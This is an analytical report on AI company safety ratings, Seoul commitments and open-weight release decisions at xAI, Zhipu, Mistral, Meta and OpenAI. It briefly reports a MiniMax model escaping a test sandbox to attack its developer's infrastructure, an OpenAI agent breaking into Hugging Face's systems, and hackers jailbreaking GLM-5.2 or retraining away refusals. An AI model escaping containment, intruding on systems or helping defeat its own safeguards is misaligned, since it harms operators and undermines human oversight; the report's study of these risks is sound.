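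The first remark overstates the effect of regulation on Zhipu's score. DeepSeek works under the same national laws but scored 0.47, compared with Zhipu's 0.88. Zhipu had returned the survey, reported emergency drills and described a safety team, while DeepSeek had done none of this for the index. Regulation may have raised both scores, but Zhipu's own unaudited disclosures probably account for much of the difference between them.

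### Why xAI still led on frameworks

xAI's D for its framework put it one step above Zhipu, which had none. Reviewers found "some useful threat modeling" in xAI's document, along with thresholds for identifying risks. Threat modelling means working out the steps by which someone could cause harm, as xAI had done for biological and chemical weapons. They gave it little credit beyond that.

This part of the index uses a scheme from SaferAI, the French nonprofit that had scored xAI at zero in 2024. The scheme covers whether a company identifies risks, sets measurable limits, applies safeguards and puts someone in charge. Ideally, each limit is paired with a safeguard, so that when a measure of danger passes a set level, a measure of protection has to reach a set level too. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, its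 filters will stop a stated share of attacks by expert testers.

xAI had numbers for two risks but no such pairs. It listed safeguards without saying what would trigger them or how well they had to work. It also named no one with the authority to decide on deployment, and no advisory, oversight or audit body. The panel concluded that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

The panel's conclusion is fair in practice, though a little harsh on the first point. xAI applied its two limits to the risk left after safeguards and called them criteria for deployment, so a system that failed them was in principle unfit to release. But xAI had also written that the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks that a benchmark revealed, and it named nobody to apply that exception.

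The July 2026 edition also based xAI's grade on the company's August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December. The oversight probably made little difference, since the December version kept both limits. The June 2026 version could change the grade in either direction, because it has a fuller decision procedure but no numbers.

xAI's three grades for frameworks don't follow the changes in its documents very closely. It got a D+ for the draft with example limits, and another D+ after it had adopted two real ones. It then got a D for the same August text. Two of the December reviewers had left by July 2026 and one new one had joined, and the remaining reviewers may have come to expect more. A third of a letter is too small a change to show that xAI's framework had become worse.

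Zhipu's D- is harder to defend. On the institute's grading scale, an F is for companies with "no credible framework" and a D is for those with a weak one. Zhipu told the institute that it had not published a framework. Reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team and for signing the Chinese commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". A safety team has some value, but the public still can't know from this how much risk the company would accept. By the institute's own scale, Zhipu should have received an F, as Mistral did.

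SaferAI's role in the index shrank over the year. In July 2025 the institute credited it with all the analysis of company frameworks. A year later SaferAI supplied the scheme and its underlying evidence, and the institute left all the scoring to the panel. SaferAI continued to publish its own ranking of companies' frameworks, last updated in July 2026. Because the two projects share a method and much of their evidence, agreement between them would only weakly confirm that either is right.

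### Mistral's first grade

The institute chose companies for the July 2026 edition partly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard and partly by region, with at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was the only European company. It received an F in five domains and a D- in information sharing, where it had at least signed the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments.

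Mistral scored low mainly because it had disclosed very little and its model, Mistral Large 3, did badly in external tests. The company had no public framework, returned no survey, and gave the panel almost nothing to assess on dangerous capabilities. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.50 on TrustLLM and 69.3 on the Center for AI Safety's tests, the worst results among the companies with scores.

One of those tests was MASK, the honesty test from xAI's 2025 frameworks. Mistral Large 3 scored 58.6%, Grok 4.3 scored 48.3% and GLM-5.1 scored 15.8%. xAI's 2025 limit was a maximum of 50%, so Grok 4.3 would have passed narrowly and Mistral's model would have failed. Stein-Perlman's objections to MASK apply here too, but the result shows that outsiders could have checked Mistral against a limit if Mistral had set one.

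Another test asks virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. If lower scores are better, as in the rest of the set, Mistral Large 3 refused none of the questions, GLM-5.1 refused fewer than 2%, and Grok 4.3 refused over half. If the testers used Grok through xAI's own service, much of its result may come from filters that a downloaded copy would lack.

The institute advised Mistral to publish a framework, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its test results. It also noted that Mistral's leaders regularly play down extreme risks. The index counts leaders' public statements on such risks under information sharing, where Mistral's D- was only one step below xAI's and Zhipu's grade, so those statements explain little of the gap between the companies. Mistral would still have the worst set of grades without that domain.

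### The indicator for the Seoul commitments

The institute added an indicator for the Seoul commitments in December 2025. In July 2026 it recorded that all three companies had signed. It listed xAI's framework as published, with implementation in progress, and Mistral's and Zhipu's as "not published".

The entry for xAI may be out of date, because the company had not answered the 2026 survey and the entry matches its 2025 answer. Nobody outside xAI had confirmed how much of the framework the company had put into practice.

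This indicator is the index's most direct check on the pledge, but it has little effect on the scores. It is one of ten in the information-sharing domain and would make up a sixtieth of a company's overall grade if a reviewer weighted all ten equally. Zhipu's missing framework also counts in the frameworks domain, but it lowered the company's score there less than one might expect. The indicator also doesn't distinguish a company that met the February 2025 deadline from one that published a year later. Mistral received a favourable entry just for signing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba were marked "not signed".

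### The indicator for fine-tuning and open weights

The indicator most relevant to open release is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". It distinguishes fine-tuning on the developer's own platform, where the main filters stay in place, from full releases of weights, and records whether released models have tamper-resistant safeguards.

| Company | Most capable model's weights | Weights the institute lists as released | Tamper-resistant safeguards |
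|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | kept private | Grok 1, an older model | none |
| Zhipu | released | its frontier model | none |
| Mistral | released | its frontier models | none |

Zhipu and Mistral were publishing their best models without protection against retraining, while xAI kept its best model on its own servers. On this indicator alone, xAI should have done better than the other two. But the indicator is part of the current harms domain, where Zhipu got a C- and xAI an F, so the reviewers evidently gave other evidence much more weight.

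Another indicator in the same domain favors open weights. Under user privacy, the institute records whether people can download a company's frontier model and run it privately, and Zhipu's can be. Both views of open weights are reasonable, but the panel did not publish how it weighed them, so readers can't tell whether open release raised or lowered Zhipu's grade.

The evidence for this indicator is also thin. The xAI entry omits Grok 2.5, whose weights the company had published in August 2025. In the Mistral entry, a link labelled as going to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, opens a Google search. Reviewers had to work from sheets that nobody had checked very carefully, though these errors don't change the basic picture.

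The index doesn't cover how a company decides whether to publish weights. The institute advised only Meta to be more careful about it, recommending tamper-resistant safeguards in July 2025 and "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights" in December. The same advice would have suited Zhipu at least as well, since it was releasing the weights of its most capable models.

### How far to trust the grades

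The overall scores are given to two decimal places, but the panel is small. The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose four people grade each domain, the minimum in the 2024 edition. If one of them changes one mark by a full letter, the domain average moves by a quarter of a letter and the overall score by about 0.04. In December 2025 xAI led Zhipu by 0.05, only slightly more than the effect of one such change. In July 2026 Zhipu led by 0.23, and it would take five or six such changes to reverse the order.

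The reviewers depend on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work and must assume official reports are truthful. Relying on public documents probably hurts Mistral most, because any framework it has given to EU regulators wouldn't count toward its rating. This reliance is much less of a problem for judging the Seoul pledge, because publication was what the companies had promised.

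The institute also campaigns on large-scale AI risks, and one indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. In July 2026 Zhipu got credit for both and xAI for neither. The effect can't have been very large, because with equal weights, going from an F to an A on both indicators would add 0.13 to the overall score. Both companies received a D for information sharing.

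Several reviewers also have strong public views. In the institute's summary, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, heads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers who worry less about extreme risks might have given existential safety less than a sixth of the grade, but they would still have found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu.

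Comparisons between editions need the most caution because the indicators changed. Current harms, the domain that put Zhipu ahead of xAI, had eight indicators in July 2025, seven in December and nine in July 2026. The institute dropped two tests of resistance to attack after the July 2025 edition and added indicators for major incidents and military use in the July 2026 edition. Zhipu's grade in that domain rose from a D to a C- between December and July 2026, and some of the rise may come from the change in indicators. xAI already had an F in the domain in December, before the scandal over Grok's images, so the new indicator for incidents can't explain its fall in the overall ranking.

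## What other signatories' frameworks say about releasing weights

Among the signatories that publish weights, Meta has the clearest written procedure for deciding when to do so. When considering an open release, it retrains the model to bring out dangerous abilities and compares the results with its risk thresholds. It keeps the weights closed if its safeguards can't reduce the risk enough.

### How the frameworks treat weights

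In its framework, a company can set a separate test for open release, treat open release as one form of deployment, discuss weights only as something to protect, or leave the subject out.

Meta sets a separate test and also treats open release as deployment. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, lists five forms of deployment: internal use, release to a few vetted outsiders, a trial with a small share of users, closed release in Meta's products, and open release. The Seoul text did not settle whether open release counts as deployment.

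xAI's June 2026 framework mostly treats weights as something to protect. The company also considers its "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, but sets no test for publishing weights.

Under OpenAI's general deployment rule, which METR quotes in the December 2025 edition of its comparison of frameworks, the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Its tests of gpt-oss, described below, show that it applied its capability levels to published weights too.

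METR's comparison gives a less direct view of the other companies. The table shows four of its nine elements that matter for open release.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Security for weights | Conditions for halting deployment | Tests designed to bring out full ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | yes |
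| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | no | yes | no | no |
| Cohere | no | yes | no | no |
| xAI | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every company in the table has measures against the theft of weights. None of METR's nine elements covers publishing weights, so the comparison doesn't show which companies have a rule on it. Between March and December 2025, Nvidia's total rose from three elements to five, Cohere's from three to four, and xAI's from five to six.

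The wording of a threshold also affects how well it would work for an open model. G42's biological threshold concerns a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. This describes an ability, so it makes sense for both hosted and downloaded models. Microsoft rates a model "low" for weapons risk if it doesn't respond to relevant queries or gives only public information. A hosted model could earn that rating by refusing, but a user could train the refusals out of a downloaded copy.

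Nvidia bases its risk categories partly on a model's intended use, which the developer can't control once other people have the weights. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code.

### Meta's procedure

Meta starts by recording how it plans to deploy a model, because the plan determines which tests follow. It also picks existing models of similar ability for comparison.

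Meta usually tests a version without safeguards, and it may train the model to stop refusing requests. If Meta might publish the weights or let customers fine-tune a hosted model, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject itself to estimate how capable someone else could make it.

For cyberattacks, the first tests are simple hacking challenges with one target and few defences, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". This limit is stricter than it looks because a model that succeeds on 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

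A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta won't go ahead with that form of deployment until it has run harder tests. The rating stands if, for example, the model breaks into a company-sized network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta gives these ratings for a particular form of deployment, and it tests the open version of a model after extra training. The same model could therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as an open release. None of xAI's frameworks makes this distinction.

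For chemical and biological weapons, Meta asks whether the model could substantially help with any of several scenarios, such as a small, low-skilled group gaining enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. Its tests may include benchmarks, red-teaming by experts and studies with human participants. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely under any form of deployment, including internal use, so open release matters less for that risk.

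If Meta rates a model's risk as "high", it keeps the weights closed unless it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta tests a hosted model's safeguards against users who try jailbreaks, and for an open release it also considers attackers who retrain the model.

Applied strictly, this would block most open releases of models rated "high", because retraining can so easily undo the refusals.

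However, Meta's example figures allow a less strict reading. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier kinds of deployment, but it doesn't specify whether an open model has to reach them after hostile retraining.

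Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the rating. Either can ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the model, although another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Outside experts may contribute to the assessment, but the framework gives them no veto. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported that Meta had announced an independent board structure for governing model releases, which may reduce management's control over the decision.

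For each frontier release, Meta also commits to publishing a report on its tests and its reasons for the release. If it later publishes the weights of a model it had only hosted, it must update the report. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu could have adopted this rule even without Meta's resources for testing.

### What Meta changed after February 2025

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Seoul deadline. That version attached "Do not release" to a "high" rating and "Stop" to a "critical" rating. In 2026 Meta changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations". It had also promised to "stop development" if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk, but the corresponding sentence in the 2026 version omits those words.

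The new version still makes continued work conditional on acceptable risk, so in theory a dangerous model stays closed under either text. But the new version also requires someone to judge how long the safeguards will last, which the old instruction did not, and for published weights that judgment is the hardest part to get right.

Meta also lowered the threshold for a "high" or "critical" rating. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the model was essential to the scenario. Since 2026 the model has usually only had to be a material factor. The old wording could exempt almost any model with an equally capable rival, because an attacker could use the rival instead.

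Meta also broadened its definition of a frontier model. The 2025 framework covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The new version covers any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's earlier models or was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A similar definition in Mistral's or Zhipu's framework would close the loophole that the Seoul text leaves for companies behind the leaders.

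The 2026 version also filled a gap in disclosure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) pointed out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which didn't require one.

By October 2026 Meta was using the newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and had applied it to Muse Spark Open, a large model for coding and other long tasks. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because of the open release, and that the model had met the framework's thresholds for release.

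Meta published the weights with a model card containing detailed results, and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders would therefore see the complete evidence only after Meta could no longer take the weights back. The model runs on two desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a hosting company that might notice abuse.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

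The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the "High" level in both areas. Based on these results, publishing the weights was consistent with OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI ran malicious fine-tuning on the larger gpt-oss model in light of advice from METR and other outside reviewers. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's methods and classed six of them as highly urgent. Of the 17, seven were about getting the model to show its full ability, and six were about additional evaluations and benchmarks. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of repairing laboratory protocols that xAI had included in its drafts. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's ProtocolQA result could decide whether OpenAI rated it "High".

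Such tests show only what one team achieved with the methods it had at the time, and later users may find better ones. But they give a company a result to compare with a threshold before release.

### Signatories without a framework, and MiniMax M4

METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks did not include eight of the twenty signatories: Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, Inflection AI and Samsung. At least four of them release weights (Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute), and the institute's head had promoted open models at the time of the pledge. A rule on open release would matter most for companies like these.

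MiniMax has nevertheless shown some restraint. It restricted some capabilities of its new flagship model, M4, in the general public release and planned to offer them separately to a limited set of approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

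MiniMax had good reason to be careful. In the company's own tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, and it found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of open-source code. It also linked several vulnerabilities to escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its defences.

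How much the restriction helps depends on how MiniMax made it. A user could probably retrain the public version to stop refusing requests, but would find it harder to restore skills that this version never learned. Ma doesn't report which method the company used, or what result would have led it to withhold the model altogether.

DeepSeek, which hasn't signed the Seoul commitments, published a risk policy in late 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models.

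### A proposal for graded release

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels proposed that developers decide how openly to release a model by assessing its risks, rather than simply choosing between open and closed. A developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks, and would restrict access or withhold the model when there is a credible threat of misuse.

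They also argue against treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest models would be pointless for the smallest.

The proposal would also have AI safety institutes and other experts define risks and thresholds, and governments enforce standards and prepare society for misuse. This would correct a weakness of the Seoul approach, in which each company judges its own releases. It would also require institutions with the access and staff to check many models quickly, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for them to apply.

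Meta's releases in 2026 resemble a graded system in practice. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a relatively small model. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August and released the open version of Muse Spark in October. It kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, for security and performance reasons according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

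These decisions show that a company can support open release without publishing everything it makes. Safety may not have determined the order, though, because performance is partly a commercial reason.

### When comparable weights are already available

A developer that follows such a rule achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable model from someone else. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that another company can release a model "with minimal evaluation" even if the first considers it too dangerous to publish. The company that holds back may lose users and influence while the public gains hardly any safety.

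Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a related case for American open models. He argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and that Meta's open releases are critical to challenging Chinese ones such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). If Chinese weights will be available anyway, keeping American weights closed mainly affects whose models people use.

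A company can test part of this argument before releasing a model. OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with other models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but didn't substantially advance the frontier. Such a comparison is much better evidence than a general statement that similar models exist.

Model releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose the best available weights give an attacker a 5% chance of success, and five companies in turn each publish a model that adds two percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that it added little, but the attacker's chance has risen to 15%.

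Some frameworks avoid this by measuring against a fixed starting point. OpenAI's "High" level for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Meta describes its main cyber scenarios in terms of what attackers could do without frontier AI. Under these definitions, a rival's release doesn't lower a model's measured risk. In Meta's human studies, however, the comparison group may use existing AI models, so a rival's release could make Meta's model look safer.

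The objection also assumes that other developers will keep publishing whatever they build. That was more plausible in 2025 than at the end of 2026, when MiniMax had restricted M4, Zhipu had delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reportedly announced new limits of their own. If every company waits for the others to hold back first, none has a reason to do so, which is why a joint pledge made sense. A signatory that wanted to take rivals' releases into account could still have said so in its framework, stating what comparison it would make and setting a limit that no rival's release could raise.

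## How the three companies released weights in practice

None of the three companies is known to have said, before publishing a model's weights, what test result would have made it withhold them. Zhipu and Mistral did delay publishing the weights of their strongest models in 2026, Zhipu by two weeks and Mistral by about three, while outsiders tried the models. xAI published the weights of an older model in August 2025 with no sign of safety testing. It has not yet published the newer weights that Musk promised.

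The releases can be compared on five points: whether the company announced a criterion for publishing the weights, what it tested, who approved the release, what result would have stopped it, and what the company published afterwards. Meta's framework covers most of these in advance. For Zhipu, Mistral and xAI, the answers have to come from launch posts, model cards, licences and news reports.

### Grok 2.5

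xAI uploaded the weights of Grok 2.5 to Hugging Face over the weekend of 23 and 24 August 2025, a few days after the date on its new framework. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported that Musk called it the company's "best model last year". By then xAI was already hosting Grok 4.

xAI seems to have chosen which models to release only by their age. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow Grok 2 in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes a pattern, starting with Grok 1 in 2024, of xAI publishing a previous generation once the newer one is stable.

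This amounts to a slow staged release, and it has some safety value, partly because other developers will usually have published something as capable in the meantime. But the release date depends on when the next model is ready, not on what the old one can do, and a model that could give serious help with a weapon could still do so a year later.

No safety test of the Grok 2.5 weights is known. In its model card, xAI explains how to run the model on eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, and names the licence. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose about their open models, found that the card "provides only usage information" and found no paper or datasheet. xAI says the weights went through post-training, the later stage of training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse some requests, but the card is not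 known to give any refusal rate.

xAI could have applied the two limits in its framework of 20 August. On the honesty test MASK, where the limit was under half, Stein-Perlman had put Grok 2 at 63%. The published repository is called "grok-2", and The Decoder uses the names Grok 2 and Grok 2.5 for the same release, so his figure concerns either this model or a close predecessor. If it holds for the published version, xAI released the weights of a model that failed a limit it had adopted the same week.

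The other limit concerned restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and xAI reported no answer rate for Grok 2.5, with or without its filters.

xAI could reply that the framework was meant for new systems, or that a model from 2024 was no longer at the frontier and therefore fell outside the Seoul pledge. The second point is fairly strong. DeepSeek had published R1 seven months earlier, and Grok 2.5 probably added little to what an attacker could already download. Of the releases compared here, the one with the least visible testing may also have been the least dangerous. But xAI did not make either argument publicly, as far as is known, and a sentence or two in the model card would have been enough.

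The licence is more detailed than the safety information. According to The Decoder, research and non-commercial use are free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model to develop or train other large AI models. Anyone who redistributes it must credit xAI. The engineer Tim Kellogg called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms", according to *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* in Outlook Business. The ban on training other large models protects xAI's business but does little to stop someone who wants help with a crime and would ignore the licence.

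xAI revised the licence that November. The opening lines, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *xAI Community License Agreement 2025*, apply it to any materials that xAI designates, so the company could use the same text for later weights.

Outlook Business also pointed to the timing of the Grok 2.5 release. Earlier in 2025, hosted versions of Grok had produced antisemitic and conspiratorial answers, and in some posts the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, published some of its internal prompts and hurriedly changed its moderation. It could not have made such a change to downloaded copies of Grok 2.5.

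Six months after the release, in February 2026, Musk answered "Yes" on X to a question about making Grok 3 openly available, according to TechBriefly. By early December 2026, no report had emerged that xAI had published the weights of Grok 3 or any later Grok model. xAI has given no known reason. It may have changed its mind for safety or commercial reasons, or it may just not have done it yet. Because xAI never said what would qualify a model for release, outsiders can't tell whether Grok 3 failed a test.

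### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, first as a hosted model and then as weights. On 14 June, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use the model, but there were no weights on Hugging Face and no model card. The weights were out by 25 June. Zhipu is not known to have given a safety reason for the delay or any condition for releasing the weights.

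The reaction gave Zhipu a reason to be more careful next time. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. The model also helped Hugging Face, which said in July that it had used GLM-5.2 to defend against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems, after leading American models had declined to help.

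Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. This was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

This was only partly a surprise, because Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the company had not intended the model's ability to exploit them to rise so much.

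The table gives Zhipu's own figures for its two models and, for comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen of the news agency Reuters describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. (Zhipu's model card lists the same comparison scores under Fable 5.)

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
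|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | find a security flaw in code and confirm that it is real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | turn known flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | complete attack-development tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | the same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Most coverage led with GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym because it was slightly above Anthropic's score. That result is less useful for judging the danger of publishing the weights than the other rows in the table. Two open models had already come close, with GLM-5.2 scoring 77.2% and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scoring 80.0%, so GLM-5.3's weights would have given attackers only a little more help finding flaws. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 and well above Kimi K3's 32.2%. Judged by marginal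 risk, the reason to withhold the weights is the model's ability to build attacks.

Zhipu describes its methods in unusual detail. It ran CyberGym once over 1,507 tasks, removed the files' revision history, and allowed internet access only to a short list of sites, so that the model could not look up answers. For ExploitGym, Zhipu adjusted the hours for how fast each provider runs its model, so that faster hardware would not give a model an advantage. The Italian technology firm noze, in its analysis *GLM-5.3*, considers that choice defensible but points out that a reader who sees only the table would misunderstand the hours. noze also notes that Zhipu lists only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models as ones it ran on ExploitGym, so the American models' scores must come from elsewhere.

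### What Zhipu did in the two weeks

Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. Zhipu planned to release the weights within two weeks, after evaluating the model's safety and hardening it. According to 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, a launch report for the Chinese site DoNews, the aim was to limit the model's usefulness for attacks as far as possible while keeping its value for defence.

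Zhipu reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. The programme began with a small group of launch partners, and Zhipu planned to add others "through a consistent and responsible process". Baptista and Chen likened the programme to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted scheme for Mythos.

The company also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights. Zhipu acknowledged in a post on X that once the weights were public, it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model, Axios reported.

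That statement is honest, but it raises a problem for the trusted access programme. If the published weights could perform the restricted functions, anyone with enough hardware could use them without applying for access. A user could also try to train away the model's refusals if the hardening had made it refuse those functions.

Zhipu has not said which tests it or its partners ran in the two weeks. No report shows that they tested GLM-5.3 by retraining it for hacking, the kind of test that Zhipu's paper with Concordia AI recommends. Zhipu also has not named anyone who approved the release, or any result that would have prevented it.

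Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese practice in managing the risks of open weights was "becoming more sophisticated". Wagner follows Chinese developers closely, and nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier case. But his employer had worked with Zhipu on this subject. His remark also concerns only the public justification, and doesn't establish that the tests were good or that Zhipu would have withheld the weights if the tests had gone badly.

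### The date of the weights and what came with them

Sources disagree about when Zhipu released the GLM-5.3 weights. noze gives the date as 25 August and describes the release as three days early. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report of 29 August, says Zhipu announced the release on the evening of 28 August.

Zhipu almost certainly released the weights publicly on the later date, 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. Hugging Face's record of the repository, *GLM-5.3* (2026), shows that Zhipu created it on 25 August, which is probably where noze's date comes from. But a developer can create a repository privately, upload the files and open it to the public later.

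Zhipu released the GLM-5.3 weights under a new licence. GLM-5.2 had used the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the material. The new licence follows it closely but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

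This review is the only safety condition known to apply to the published weights. It is strange that it applies to the largest cloud companies, which have security staff, customer records and a reputation to protect, but not to a small hosting firm with no monitoring or a criminal running the model on rented machines. Reviewing the large hosts could still help, because a careless one could make the model available to millions of people. The review also gives Zhipu some say over the companies most likely to compete with its own hosted service.

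Zhipu is not known to have published any results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. The model card covers performance, test methods and instructions for running the model. The repository contains result files named after coding and general-knowledge tests, but nothing that looks like a safety report. The repository isn't "gated" on Hugging Face, so people can download the files without asking for access.

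Zhipu had said that it would harden the model to limit its ability to attack, yet the card gives the same scores that Zhipu announced on 14 August, 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Either the hardening didn't affect these abilities, or Zhipu reprinted the launch scores without testing the final version. The second explanation seems more likely, because the card dates another of its scores to launch day. Either way, the card doesn't show what changed during the two weeks.

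There is one hint that something did change. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces results from a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, in which GLM-5.3 scored only 29% at finding, reproducing and patching flaws, while the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%. Refusals could explain the gap, since a model that refuses such tasks gets a low score however able it is, but so could other differences between the models or the test settings.

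### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model, on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In its launch post, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, security leaders and government authorities. The weights were out on 29 October, when Stanciuc reported the release. The reason for the two-day delay is not known.

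Mistral wrote that it was red-teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". These testers used a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, while the public used a more restricted one. This made sense for an open release because users can remove many of the restrictions.

Mistral did not identify the authorities. If they were French, their involvement would fit the Seoul text's provision for advice from home governments. But Mistral is not known to have said that any authority could delay or block the release.

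Neither of Mistral's two posts is known to state a condition for publishing the weights. The first makes an unconditional promise and sets a date. The second announced the release and said Mistral was committed to building the world's most capable models "and releasing them openly". Taken literally, that commits the company to publishing more as its models become more capable, whereas a risk threshold would require it to stop at some point.

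Mistral also changed the model while outsiders were testing it. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work done through typed commands. The company had planned this and told Franzen that the preview would give it time to continue training and tune the final version.

A partner who examined the model in the first week saw a less capable version than the one people later downloaded, so the testing is weaker evidence about the published weights. This gap can matter, since post-training alone more than doubled a score for building attacks in the case of GLM-5.3. Mistral may have repeated its tests on the final version, but it has published no schedule that would show this.

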